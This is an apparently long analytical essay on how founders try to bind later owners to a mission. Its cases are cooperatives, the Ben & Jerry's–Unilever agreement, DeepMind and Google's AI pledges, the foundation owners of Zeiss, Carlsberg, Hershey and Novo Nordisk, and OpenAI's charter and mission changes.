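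Scholars disagree about why Fagor went bankrupt. Some see the bankruptcy as the natural result of the cooperative coming to resemble an ordinary company. Others blame its democracy, because its elected bodies struggled to supervise managers and make hard decisions quickly. Spain's housing crash had also reduced demand for new appliances.

### Do cooperatives inevitably degenerate?

The degeneration thesis holds that cooperatives will inevitably either fail commercially or come to resemble ordinary companies. Errasti, Bretos and colleagues (2018) trace its modern form to work from the 1970s and 1980s, and contrast it with a "regeneration thesis," which holds that cooperatives can keep or recover their democratic character.

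An example shows why a successful cooperative might stop admitting members. Suppose 100 members share €5 million a year, or €50,000 each, and could hire people to do the same work for €30,000. Whenever a member retires, the others gain by replacing them with an employee. Once only 50 members are left, each receives €70,000, and when there are 10, each receives €230,000. The cooperative of 100 equal members has then become a firm with 10 owners and 90 employees, without anyone selling the business or drawing on its reserves.

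The evidence suggests that cooperatives are not bound to fail. The economist Burdin followed Uruguayan firms over many years and found that, after accounting for taxes and excluding the smallest firms, worker-managed firms were 29 percent less likely than other firms to close in any given period. The Sustainable Economies Law Center's *Worker Cooperatives* summarizes a survey of studies from five countries, including Britain and France, that also found lower closure rates among worker cooperatives.

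Selection may explain part of the difference. Monteiro and Stewart (2012), in *Scale, Scope and Survival*, found that Portuguese cooperatives closed less often than other firms but were also founded less often, and that they favored industries with less risk and more market power. Virginie Pérotin, an economist who studies worker cooperatives, told Shareable in *3 surprising facts that will change the way you think about worker cooperatives* that the evidence is limited but suggests these cooperatives survive at least as well as other firms.

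Survival studies cannot show whether a cooperative has kept its character, since the firm with 10 owners and 90 employees would count as a survivor. Data on who works in cooperatives are more useful. Uruguay's social security records from 1997 to 2010, which cover both members and employees, suggest that worker cooperatives there did not generally replace members with employees. One Mondragon cooperative, Fagor Ederlan, has also worked to turn a Spanish subsidiary into a cooperative. But existing members have to agree to such a change, and in the example above, each employee admitted as a member would reduce the existing members' pay.

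## Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind: promises made by a buyer

The members of LV= could vote against a buyer, but founders who have agreed to sell can only bargain over what the buyer promises. In 2000 Unilever, a food and household goods multinational, bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company known for its political campaigns, and promised that an independent board would look after Ben & Jerry's social mission. Ben & Jerry's directors have since sued twice over the agreement. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and reportedly promised to limit what it did with the technology, but it has never published the terms.

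### How the merger agreement divided control

The merger agreement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, which co-founder Ben Cohen attached to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), created a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, including the chief executive's. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, whom Unilever had to elect even though it owned all the shares.

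| Matter | Who decides | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | Which causes belong to the mission |
| Marketing, new products, product standards, use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board can block a decision that it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand | Whether the board can also block Unilever itself |
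| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after "good faith consultation" with one or two directors | How much consultation is enough |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it and the board cannot agree | How far the plan may cut spending on the mission |
| Gifts to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity | The board allocates the money, but after ten years Unilever may object to the foundation's conduct | Which objections are reasonable |
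| Removing an independent director | Unilever, but only if most of the independent directors ask | Whether a new eligibility rule counts as removal |

Unilever also had "primary responsibility" for finance, operations and everything the agreement did not give to the board, so it kept the residual control rights. But many decisions are both social and operational. Ending a license because of where the licensee sells ice cream makes a statement about human rights and also gives up revenue. The agreement leaves such disputes to the New York courts and provides no faster way to settle them.

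The agreement also lists who besides the parties can enforce particular clauses. A director can sue over her own removal. Two named individuals can jointly enforce promises about jobs, wages and a venture fund, with Unilever paying their reasonable legal costs. The list omits the clauses on the mission and the brand, so only the parties can enforce those. The parties were Unilever's American subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's, which that subsidiary owned. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The July 2000 text gives them that right only for some of the promises.

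The amendment clause has a similar weakness. On Ben & Jerry's side, a change needs the approval of directors who were already in office in April 2000, or of someone they designated, which is awkward for a promise that both sides described as perpetual.

### The 2021 decision on Israeli settlements

For twenty years, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The directors say they stopped the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and resisted cheaper ingredients. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the fullest history of what followed and strongly criticizes the board. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

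In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence that said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The board had not approved that sentence and told NBC so. Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the settlements might have meant leaving Israel altogether.

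Fried and Reiter argue that the decision was outside the board's authority because the historical mission concerned things like sustainable farming and philanthropy, the company's articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan," and Ben & Jerry's had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the mission statement attached to the merger agreement also refers to injustices in "international communities" and to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice." Under the agreement, the list of priorities is illustrative, and the mission's objectives may evolve if they stay consistent with its history. The directors' reading is therefore at least plausible, and no court has ruled on it.

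Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period, but the company had also just released disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the boycott.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the Israeli business permanently, along with rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed, according to Fortune (2022). The directors said the transfer needed their consent because it involved the trademark, while Unilever said it had the right to make the deal. One clause lets the board block "any action by the CEO", and Unilever could argue that this doesn't cover a sale made by the owner. The directors could point to another clause,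 in which Unilever promised not to prevent Ben & Jerry's from fulfilling its obligations.

A judge refused to halt the sale that August because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties had agreed in 2000 that any breach would cause irreparable damage, but the board still had to prove it.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the board caused "double trouble" by hurting Unilever's investors and bringing about the opposite of what it wanted, because Zinger can now sell the ice cream indefinitely. That is mostly fair, but Zinger did not get the English name, so the board partly separated the brand from the sales. The outcome also depended on Unilever's ability to sell part of the business without the board's approval. A guardian with a veto over such sales would have been harder to defeat, and could have cost investors more.

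### A settlement that led to another lawsuit

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to "respect and acknowledge" the board's primary responsibility, as quoted in VTDigger (2024), but this promise largely repeated the disputed words. Other terms were more specific. Unilever would pay $5 million in two installments to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and could not unreasonably withhold its consent to her choices. Under a later amendment, it would also pay Canaan Fair Trade $2 million a year for at least ten years, for almonds from Palestinian farmers or for the farmers' direct benefit.

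Unilever rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. She then chose two more, and Unilever rejected those too. The arbitrator resolved the first dispute without years of litigation, but for each new choice the parties still had to argue whether Unilever was refusing "unreasonably."

In November 2024 the directors sued again. They alleged that Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board, and later added that Unilever had stopped a post criticizing Donald Trump on his inauguration day. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they also accused Unilever of ousting the chief executive, Dave Stever, in retaliation for the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that Stever had resigned, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever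 of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

The directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation allege in their joint brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that Unilever gave the board four days to respond to Stever's planned removal and refused to provide the documents it needed. Even if a court agreed that this was not good faith consultation, Unilever would still make the final decision, so a duty to consult can delay a dismissal but cannot protect a chief executive who sides with the guardian.

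The clause covering the foundation's money was better. Ben & Jerry's had to give $1.1 million a year, adjusted upward for producer prices and sales volume, and the total reached $68 million over 24 years, according to the brief. HCA's charity care promise in Kansas City, by contrast, had no inflation adjustment. After the first ten years, however, the gifts to the foundation could stop if its "activities and performance" were no longer reasonably acceptable to Unilever. In 2025 Unilever demanded an audit and cut off funding, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing and was a pretext. Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, reported that in July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, while the new owner said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

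### A new owner and new rules for directors

Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had enshrined the company's values "in perpetuity" but that its independence was gone. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

Within days of the spin-off, Magnum adopted a nine-year term limit that counted years already served and a new code of conduct that directors had to sign. The limit ended the terms of Mittal and two others. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

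Under the merger agreement, the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director unless most of the independent directors ask it to. The directors argue that disqualifying a sitting director amounts to removal, and that an owner cannot use bylaws to cancel a contract. Magnum replies that it amended the bylaws lawfully, that the changes codified existing requirements, and that the directors gave up their objection by accepting earlier amendments in 2022.

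The agreement sets one-year terms and doesn't limit how many a director may serve, which favors the directors on term limits. Magnum has a better case for some kind of code, because the agreement required every board member to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. But the directors allege that the new code would give Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

Magnum also has a fair complaint about the original design, which gives an owner no way to remove a director for misconduct if her colleagues support her. In September 2026 it accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal disputes the companies' account of her and is suing them for defamation. Founders could have addressed the complaint about the design by letting an arbitrator, rather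 than the owner, remove a director for proven misconduct.

### The 2026 ruling

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue for Ben & Jerry's, because the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's," as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He acknowledged that this was "in tension with" the authority the agreement gave the board. He did not decide whether Unilever had suppressed the social mission.

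The directors had argued that a board with primary responsibility for the mission must be able to defend it in court, or its rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. Their argument makes commercial sense, but the agreement's list of people who could enforce particular clauses counted against it, because lawyers who grant a right to sue over some clauses usually mean to withhold it for the rest.

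Castel let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed settlement payments. The first claim fits the 2000 list, which gives anyone who was a director just before the alleged breach the right to sue over removal. An owner therefore cannot end such a lawsuit by removing the person who filed it, which was the problem California's supreme court had to solve in *Turner*. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

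Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors at the end of August, with experience in fields including civil rights and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). The former directors allege that Magnum had said it would choose the independent directors from then on. If Magnum chose these three, they may still care about the mission, but they would owe their seats to the company they are supposed to restrain.

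### DeepMind's unpublished terms

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, later said in interviews that the terms barred military or intelligence use of its technology. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board.

In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement." The agreement reportedly gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI usually means an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the agreement's definition is not public. DeepMind confirmed that its founders sat on the board but did not name the other members.

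On paper, this power is much stronger than the Ben & Jerry's board's, because it covers the company's most valuable asset. But it takes effect only once someone decides that AGI exists, and outsiders do not know who decides or what happens if Google disagrees.

DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that they had negotiated with Google for years and had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits. They reasoned that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring, and a review board of mostly senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

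The founders were in a weak position because Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research. The laboratory lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders would have had far more bargaining power in 2013, when Google still needed them to agree to a sale.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. The merged laboratory develops Gemini, Google's main AI model, which the US Defense Department began offering to its staff in December 2025. Whether this broke the 2014 promise depends on wording that the public cannot read. A ban on military use of "DeepMind's technology" might cover all of Gemini or only what the old laboratory had invented. Google and the founders may also have agreed to drop the ban.

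### Google's AI Principles

Google did publish a promise about weapons. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. That June, Google issued its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google added that the list might evolve.

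On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on AI that "supports national security." In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

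The first promise did little to bind Google, even if one accepts that argument. Elected governments have a legitimate interest in defense, and a blanket refusal may simply pass the work to another supplier. But military competition between states was foreseeable in 2018, and Google could withdraw the pledge whenever it changed its mind, without asking the employees whose protest had produced it.

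In 2014 Hassabis was a founder negotiating limits on a buyer, but by 2025 he ran Google's AI laboratory and helped explain why the company was dropping a similar limit. He may have sincerely changed his view, but someone responsible for upholding a commitment has no independent position from which to object if he also works for the owner.

### What a court added

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case, but their contract gave them a way to make Unilever pay when the two sides disagreed. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised at least $25 million for causes the directors supported, and the claims over missed payments are still pending. The directors' lawsuits also made public the merger agreement, the arbitrator's award and parts of the settlement, so outsiders can compare the companies' conduct with those documents.

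DeepMind's employees had no comparable route. *TIME* reported in August 2024 that about 200 of them had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. The letter cited Google's AI Principles and asked for a new governance body to prevent military use. The employees could only petition the managers who had signed the contracts. Six months later, Google withdrew the pledge they had cited.

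Publishing the 2014 terms would have let people check the promise, but might not have let anyone enforce it. If Google made the promise only to DeepMind, the party entitled to sue is now part of Google, much as Ben & Jerry's belonged to Unilever. The founders might have their own rights if they signed as sellers or if the contract named them. To keep the promise enforceable after they left, they would also have needed to name someone outside Google who could sue.

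## Carl Zeiss, Carlsberg and Hershey: foundations that own companies

Unilever and Google owned the shares, so they could overrule the people who had sold to them. A founder can prevent this by giving the controlling shares to a foundation, a legal body that nobody can buy because it has no owners. Its board must use the shares for the purposes in the founder's deed. Foundations control several large companies in Denmark and Germany. They usually receive dividends as well as votes, whereas Anthropic's trust elects directors but holds no economic stake.

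Most such deeds contain two promises, to look after the company and to spend its profits on a good cause. The two can conflict.

### Ernst Abbe's statute of 1896

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and a factory worker's son, became a partner in Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena in 1875. In 1891 he made a foundation the workshop's sole owner and gave it as much of his wealth as the law allowed. His statute for the foundation has 122 sections. He recorded his reasons for many of them in *Gesammelte Abhandlungen III* (Abbe, 1906), partly to help later readers interpret the statute.

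The foundation was meant to keep the optical and glass businesses going, give their workers more than private owners would permanently guarantee, and support science and the people of Jena. Abbe did not want the workers to depend on charity, so he gave them rights they could enforce in court. A worker dismissed through no fault of his own after three years' service was entitled to half a year's pay. The firm generally could not cut a fixed wage, even if it shortened the working day, and any contract that offered less than the statute was void. By contrast, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no enforceable duty to the people it is meant to benefit.

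Abbe also limited salaries. Nobody in the firm, including its top managers, could earn more than ten times the average income of workers over 24 with at least three years' service. He wanted managers to know that they could improve their own position only by improving everyone else's, and he accepted that the firm might lose some valuable people because of the limit.

Because the limit was a ratio, inflation did not erode it as it eroded HCA's charity care promise in Kansas City. But rewards for exceptional achievements did not count toward it, and managers could have raised the average by contracting out the lowest-paid work.

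An emergency clause in the 1896 text let the firm reduce pensions, severance pay and some other benefits if its main reserve fell below a third of a year's spending, or below two thirds if it had also run deficits in three of the last five years. The firm had to restore the benefits after three years without a deficit, once the reserve was back to two thirds. Abbe argued that these conditions would be met only in a real emergency, so the firm could not use the clause to evade its commitments. A revision that took effect in 1906 dropped the clause.

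### What others could change

Abbe declared the foundation's purposes, name, seat in Jena and governing bodies unalterable, along with the rules for amending everything else. For the first ten years, he could agree changes with the Foundation Administration, a department of the state ministry. If he died in that period, three people he had chosen could act for him for a limited time, which turned out to be one year. He died on January 14, 1905, and the revision took effect two weeks before their authority expired.

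After that, the Administration could amend a clause only if legal, technical or economic conditions had changed so much that the clause was impossible to keep, would soon become unworkable, or plainly defeated the founder's intentions. The amendment could go no further than necessary. Abbe wrote that administrators could not amend a clause merely because they thought another rule would work better. The test resembles cy pres, but the Administration applied it first, and a court became involved only if someone objected.

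The Administration had to announce its reasons for an amendment to the workers, the managers, Abbe's descendants in Germany, the university and the local councils, among others, and any of them could sue within a year. A court could cancel or modify the amendment but not award damages. The foundation could not exempt particular people from an amendment or compensate them for it, so it could not buy off its critics. Abbe wrote that a clause nobody was willing to defend had no right to survive.

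He also assumed that the same people could challenge conduct that changed the statute in substance without a formal amendment. That would have given them a remedy for mission drift, but he put this assumption in his recorded reasons, not in the clause on lawsuits. The list of unalterable sections also omits the section that contains the list. An administrator could try to amend that section first, though the amendment would still have to pass the ordinary test.

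### Two foundations with one statute

During the Second World War, Zeiss used forced laborers, who had none of the rights Abbe had written into the statute.

In 1945 American troops took many of the firm's managers and scientists west before Soviet forces occupied Jena. The authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Jena businesses in 1948, while the managers in the west rebuilt theirs in Oberkochen and Mainz. Each side then claimed to represent the real foundation, and each could cite one of Abbe's fallback clauses. One clause transferred the Administration's role to a successor authority in Thuringia, the region around Jena, if the state was reorganized. The eastern side said this authority was now the district council of Gera. Another clause gave the role to the optical firm's managers if no valid Administration existed. The western managers said they held their posts for life and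 had never resigned.

Abbe had called the clause on the foundation's seat unalterable, but in 1949 the government in Stuttgart approved a change to it, and the western foundation settled in Heidenheim. The eastern and western sides fought over the Zeiss name for about two decades. In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Rayner & Keeler* (1966), the House of Lords let the eastern side pursue its case in England. Britain did not recognize East Germany, so the judges treated the Gera council as acting under Soviet authority. In 1968 a US federal court awarded the American trademarks to the western side. The two sides agreed in 1971 on where each could use the name. After German reunification, the western companies took over much of the business in Jena.

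Abbe had tied a lasting purpose to a place. Enforcing that clause literally would have left the surviving western business without its foundation, so officials broke the clause and saved most of the purpose. But people who merely wanted the company for themselves could have made similar arguments, and Abbe's detailed fallback rules did not settle who was right.

In 2004 the foundation turned its businesses into two stock companies, Carl Zeiss AG and Schott AG, and kept all the shares. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute* explains that the separation was meant to clarify who is responsible for each of Abbe's goals. The current text (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024) bars the foundation from selling the shares unless a company's survival is at risk and every member of the two main governing bodies agrees.

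| Subject | Abbe's text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Jena | Heidenheim and Jena |
| Governing bodies | A ministry department, a commissioner and the firms' managers | Two state science ministers, a shareholder council and a board of the companies' executives |
| Grounds for amendment | A clause is impossible, unworkable or plainly contrary to the founder's aims | Almost the same |
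| Who may challenge an amendment | Workers, managers, descendants, the university, local councils and a few others | Workers, managers, descendants and the chair of the shareholder council |
| Top managers' pay | At most ten times workers' average income | "Reasonable" for the duties, the performance and the company's position |
| What nobody may alter | Purposes, name, seat, governing bodies and amendment rules | The same subjects |

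The last row is misleading on its own, because the seat and the governing bodies are no longer the ones Abbe declared unalterable. The university and the towns have lost their right to sue. Abbe's descendants have that right only to the third generation, so it will eventually lapse too. Most of the others who can sue work for the companies or run them.

Still, the foundation has kept many of Abbe's promises. By 1904 it was giving the University of Jena more than the state did, according to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, and it funds research today. Some of his rules for workers became unnecessary because later laws provided similar protections. For example, a 1952 statute on works councils replaced his clause on worker representation.

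### Carlsberg: from one number to two

The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and later left it his brewery. Its charter came to require it to own at least 51 percent of the company. This rule was easy to check, but it limited growth because the foundation had to buy about half of any new shares to meet the minimum.

In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed the rule to require it to hold at least 25 percent of the company's capital and 51 percent of the votes. Suppose a foundation owns 51 of a company's 100 shares, and its shares carry ten votes each while all the others carry one. Under this rule, the company can sell up to 104 new shares to outsiders. If it sells all 104, the foundation will still hold 25 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its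 part of Scottish & Newcastle, a British brewer.

The amendment kept the foundation in control and did not change the charter's scientific purpose. The minimum share of votes protects that control, while the minimum share of capital ensures that the foundation has income for its grants and loses money if it runs the company badly. With only a minimum share of votes, a foundation could control a company in which it had little at stake. Not all of the growth was profitable. The deal gave Carlsberg sole control of Baltika, a large Russian brewer, which the Russian state took over in 2023.

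### Hershey: the children and the town

Milton Hershey, an American chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine created a trust in 1909 for a school for orphans in Pennsylvania. He later gave the trust his controlling stake in his chocolate company. By 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of the votes, and more than half of the trust's money was in the company. News broke that July that the trustees wanted to sell.

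Most investment advisers would have recommended diversifying, and the deed did not require the trustees to keep the company. Workers and townspeople feared a buyer would close factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary order in September. The trustees then voted 10–7 to abandon the sale, rejecting a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

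Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) adjusts for market movements and estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. The deed named children as the beneficiaries, so on this evidence the attorney general protected the town at the children's expense.

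Later events make that less certain. In 2016 the food company Mondelez reportedly offered $107 a share. Each share had been split in two in 2004, so the offer was equivalent to $214 for a share that Wrigley had valued at $89 fourteen years earlier. A diversified portfolio would also have grown a great deal in that time, so the trust may have lost little or even gained by keeping its shares, though it did carry the risk of having so much in one company.

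The Hersheys' deed left open whether the company was part of the mission or only a way to pay for the school. Pennsylvania's legislature partly settled the question later in 2002 by requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces directors

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28 percent of its capital and 77 percent of its votes. In October 2025 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave, because they and the foundation could not agree on how quickly to renew the board. In November the shareholders elected the foundation's candidates. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who already chaired the foundation.

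The foundation's reasons were commercial, and an activist investor might have given the same ones. Novo Nordisk had been losing market share to Eli Lilly in American obesity drugs, its stock had fallen by more than half since mid-2024, and the foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly.

In this case the foundation was mainly pursuing returns, though that goal is hard to separate from its purposes. It exists to give its companies a stable basis and to support scientific and humanitarian work, which it funds from dividends. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can act quickly against a board, but not that one would accept lower profits to protect patients or the public.

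### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Danish foundation-owned companies have survived longer than others, though economists might expect them to do badly because nobody who controls them gets rich when they do well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) found this, and also found that the companies borrowed less and that the foundations kept their holdings for longer and replaced managers less often than other owners did. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite Danish data to say that such companies are about six times as likely as others to survive for forty years.

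Studies of profits show a smaller difference. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed about as well as other listed companies. *Enterprise Foundations*, a 2022 review of the research by Thomsen and Kavadis, also describes profitability as broadly comparable.

It is hard to say how much of this the foundations caused, because founders seldom give away a failing company. Suppose ownership has no effect on survival, and strong companies have a 60 percent chance of lasting forty years while weak ones have a 10 percent chance. If only strong companies get foundations and nearly all the rest are weak, foundation-owned companies would still be about six times as likely to last that long. Zeiss had also survived the years in which most young firms fail, since it was already 45 years old when Abbe's foundation became its owner. Researchers can adjust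 for age, size and industry, but not fully for a founder's private knowledge of the business.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) avoids part of this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. It covers 113 such companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 and finds better performance where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. A separate board can judge managers much as an outside owner would. The finding is still only a correlation, because well-run companies may also choose better structures. Novo Nordisk reduced this separation when the same person came to chair both the foundation's board and the company's.

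Like the survival studies of cooperatives, none of this research measures whether a company kept its founder's promise to the public.

### Who watches the foundation?

Many foundation boards choose their own successors. This can protect a mission from investors, but it can also protect the board's own members. Shareholders could not vote out Hershey's trustees, who bought a struggling golf course for about $12 million, far more than its appraised value, and collected high fees for serving on related boards. The attorney general eventually negotiated limits on their pay and a ten-year limit on their service.

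Founders can give the choice to someone else. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from its own members, who have reason to care about the research grants but no special knowledge of brewing. A Danish public authority also supervises foundations that own businesses and can remove their board members. Abbe gave the job to state officials and ordered them to put the foundation's interests first. He also made them present their accounts each year to a commission that included representatives of the university and the town, so that the foundation's money could not become a secret fund. His design depended on the state respecting the foundation's independence, which the governments that ruled Jena did not always do.

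Foundations also keep founders' rules in force after the founders die. Abbe's statute allowed the firm to employ women only in work he considered more suitable for women than for men, and the Hersheys' original deed restricted their school to white boys. The founders intended these rules as much as they intended the pensions and the schooling. Abbe's rule on women could at least be changed, because he had not put it among the unalterable sections.

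## OpenAI's founding texts and how their meaning changed

Abbe made his foundation's statute hard to amend, but the founders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, left its directors far more freedom. The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and over the next ten years it rewrote its purpose, its terms with investors and its contract with Microsoft.

### From "open source" to "all of humanity"

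OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the original certificate of incorporation and bylaws. Under the certificate, OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would try to publish its work for anyone to use. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the directors to decide how much to publish. The terms on property were much stricter, as the certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes and required that, if OpenAI closed, whatever remained go to another charity or to a government.

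The bylaws made the directors the only members, so they elected and removed one another, and only they could amend the bylaws. OpenAI also told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies or for "any role in developing commercial products", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that includes the mission OpenAI still uses, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also warned there that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less research. It accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but a public statement like the Charter is the weakest kind of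 instrument for making that commitment.

OpenAI put the new mission into its certificate in April 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the amended purpose and stresses that it is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. The amendment also replaced the aim of open sourcing technology with distributing it, which can include selling it.

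OpenAI describes its mission each year in its tax filing, and the IRS can use that description to judge whether OpenAI still qualifies for tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Filing for | Main words dropped | Main words added | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "as part of a larger community"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | None | The mission no longer included openness |
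| 2020 | "as a whole", after "humanity" | None | Probably nothing |
| 2021 | "most likely to benefit"; "help the world build safe AI technology" | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI would build and release AI itself |
| 2022 | None | "safely", before "benefits humanity" | Safety became part of the main aim |
| 2024 | "safely"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; the aim of spreading benefits "widely and evenly" | "ensure"; "all of", before "humanity" | The filing now matched the Charter's mission |

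Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring. But the word had been in the mission statement for only two years, and the new statement repeated a purpose that had been in the certificate since 2020. Removing the word therefore probably had little legal effect. The phrase about financial return had been in the filings much longer. OpenAI kept it through 2023, although it had offered investors a share of its profits since 2019.

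OpenAI's filings for 2021 to 2023 also stated a mission to "build" AI, while its certificate required it to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity. An organization required to ensure a good outcome might have a duty to close its laboratory, even though closing it would be a failure for an organization that exists to build AGI.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI explained that a race in the last stages of development could leave too little time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that the promise might typically take effect when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

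The Charter does not specify who estimates these odds. In practice OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values, and a yes would require them to stop competing. Suppose they give a rival a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and themselves 60 percent. The rival meets the example condition, but they could argue that it will not get there "before we do". If two companies each rate their own chances higher, both can use this argument to keep competing.

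In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, less than two years away. Its term differs slightly from the Charter's "AGI", and OpenAI may have expected to get there first. Still, anyone who accepted the forecast and thought Anthropic careful could have argued that the Charter's example condition had been met. OpenAI kept competing. For it to help Anthropic instead, Anthropic would have had to want the help, and an agreement between two large companies to stop competing might break antitrust law.

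OpenAI nonetheless presented the clause to the public as a real constraint. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and left out the promise (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival. But Altman did not write that the principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact. In a policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", the ones Altman had listed.

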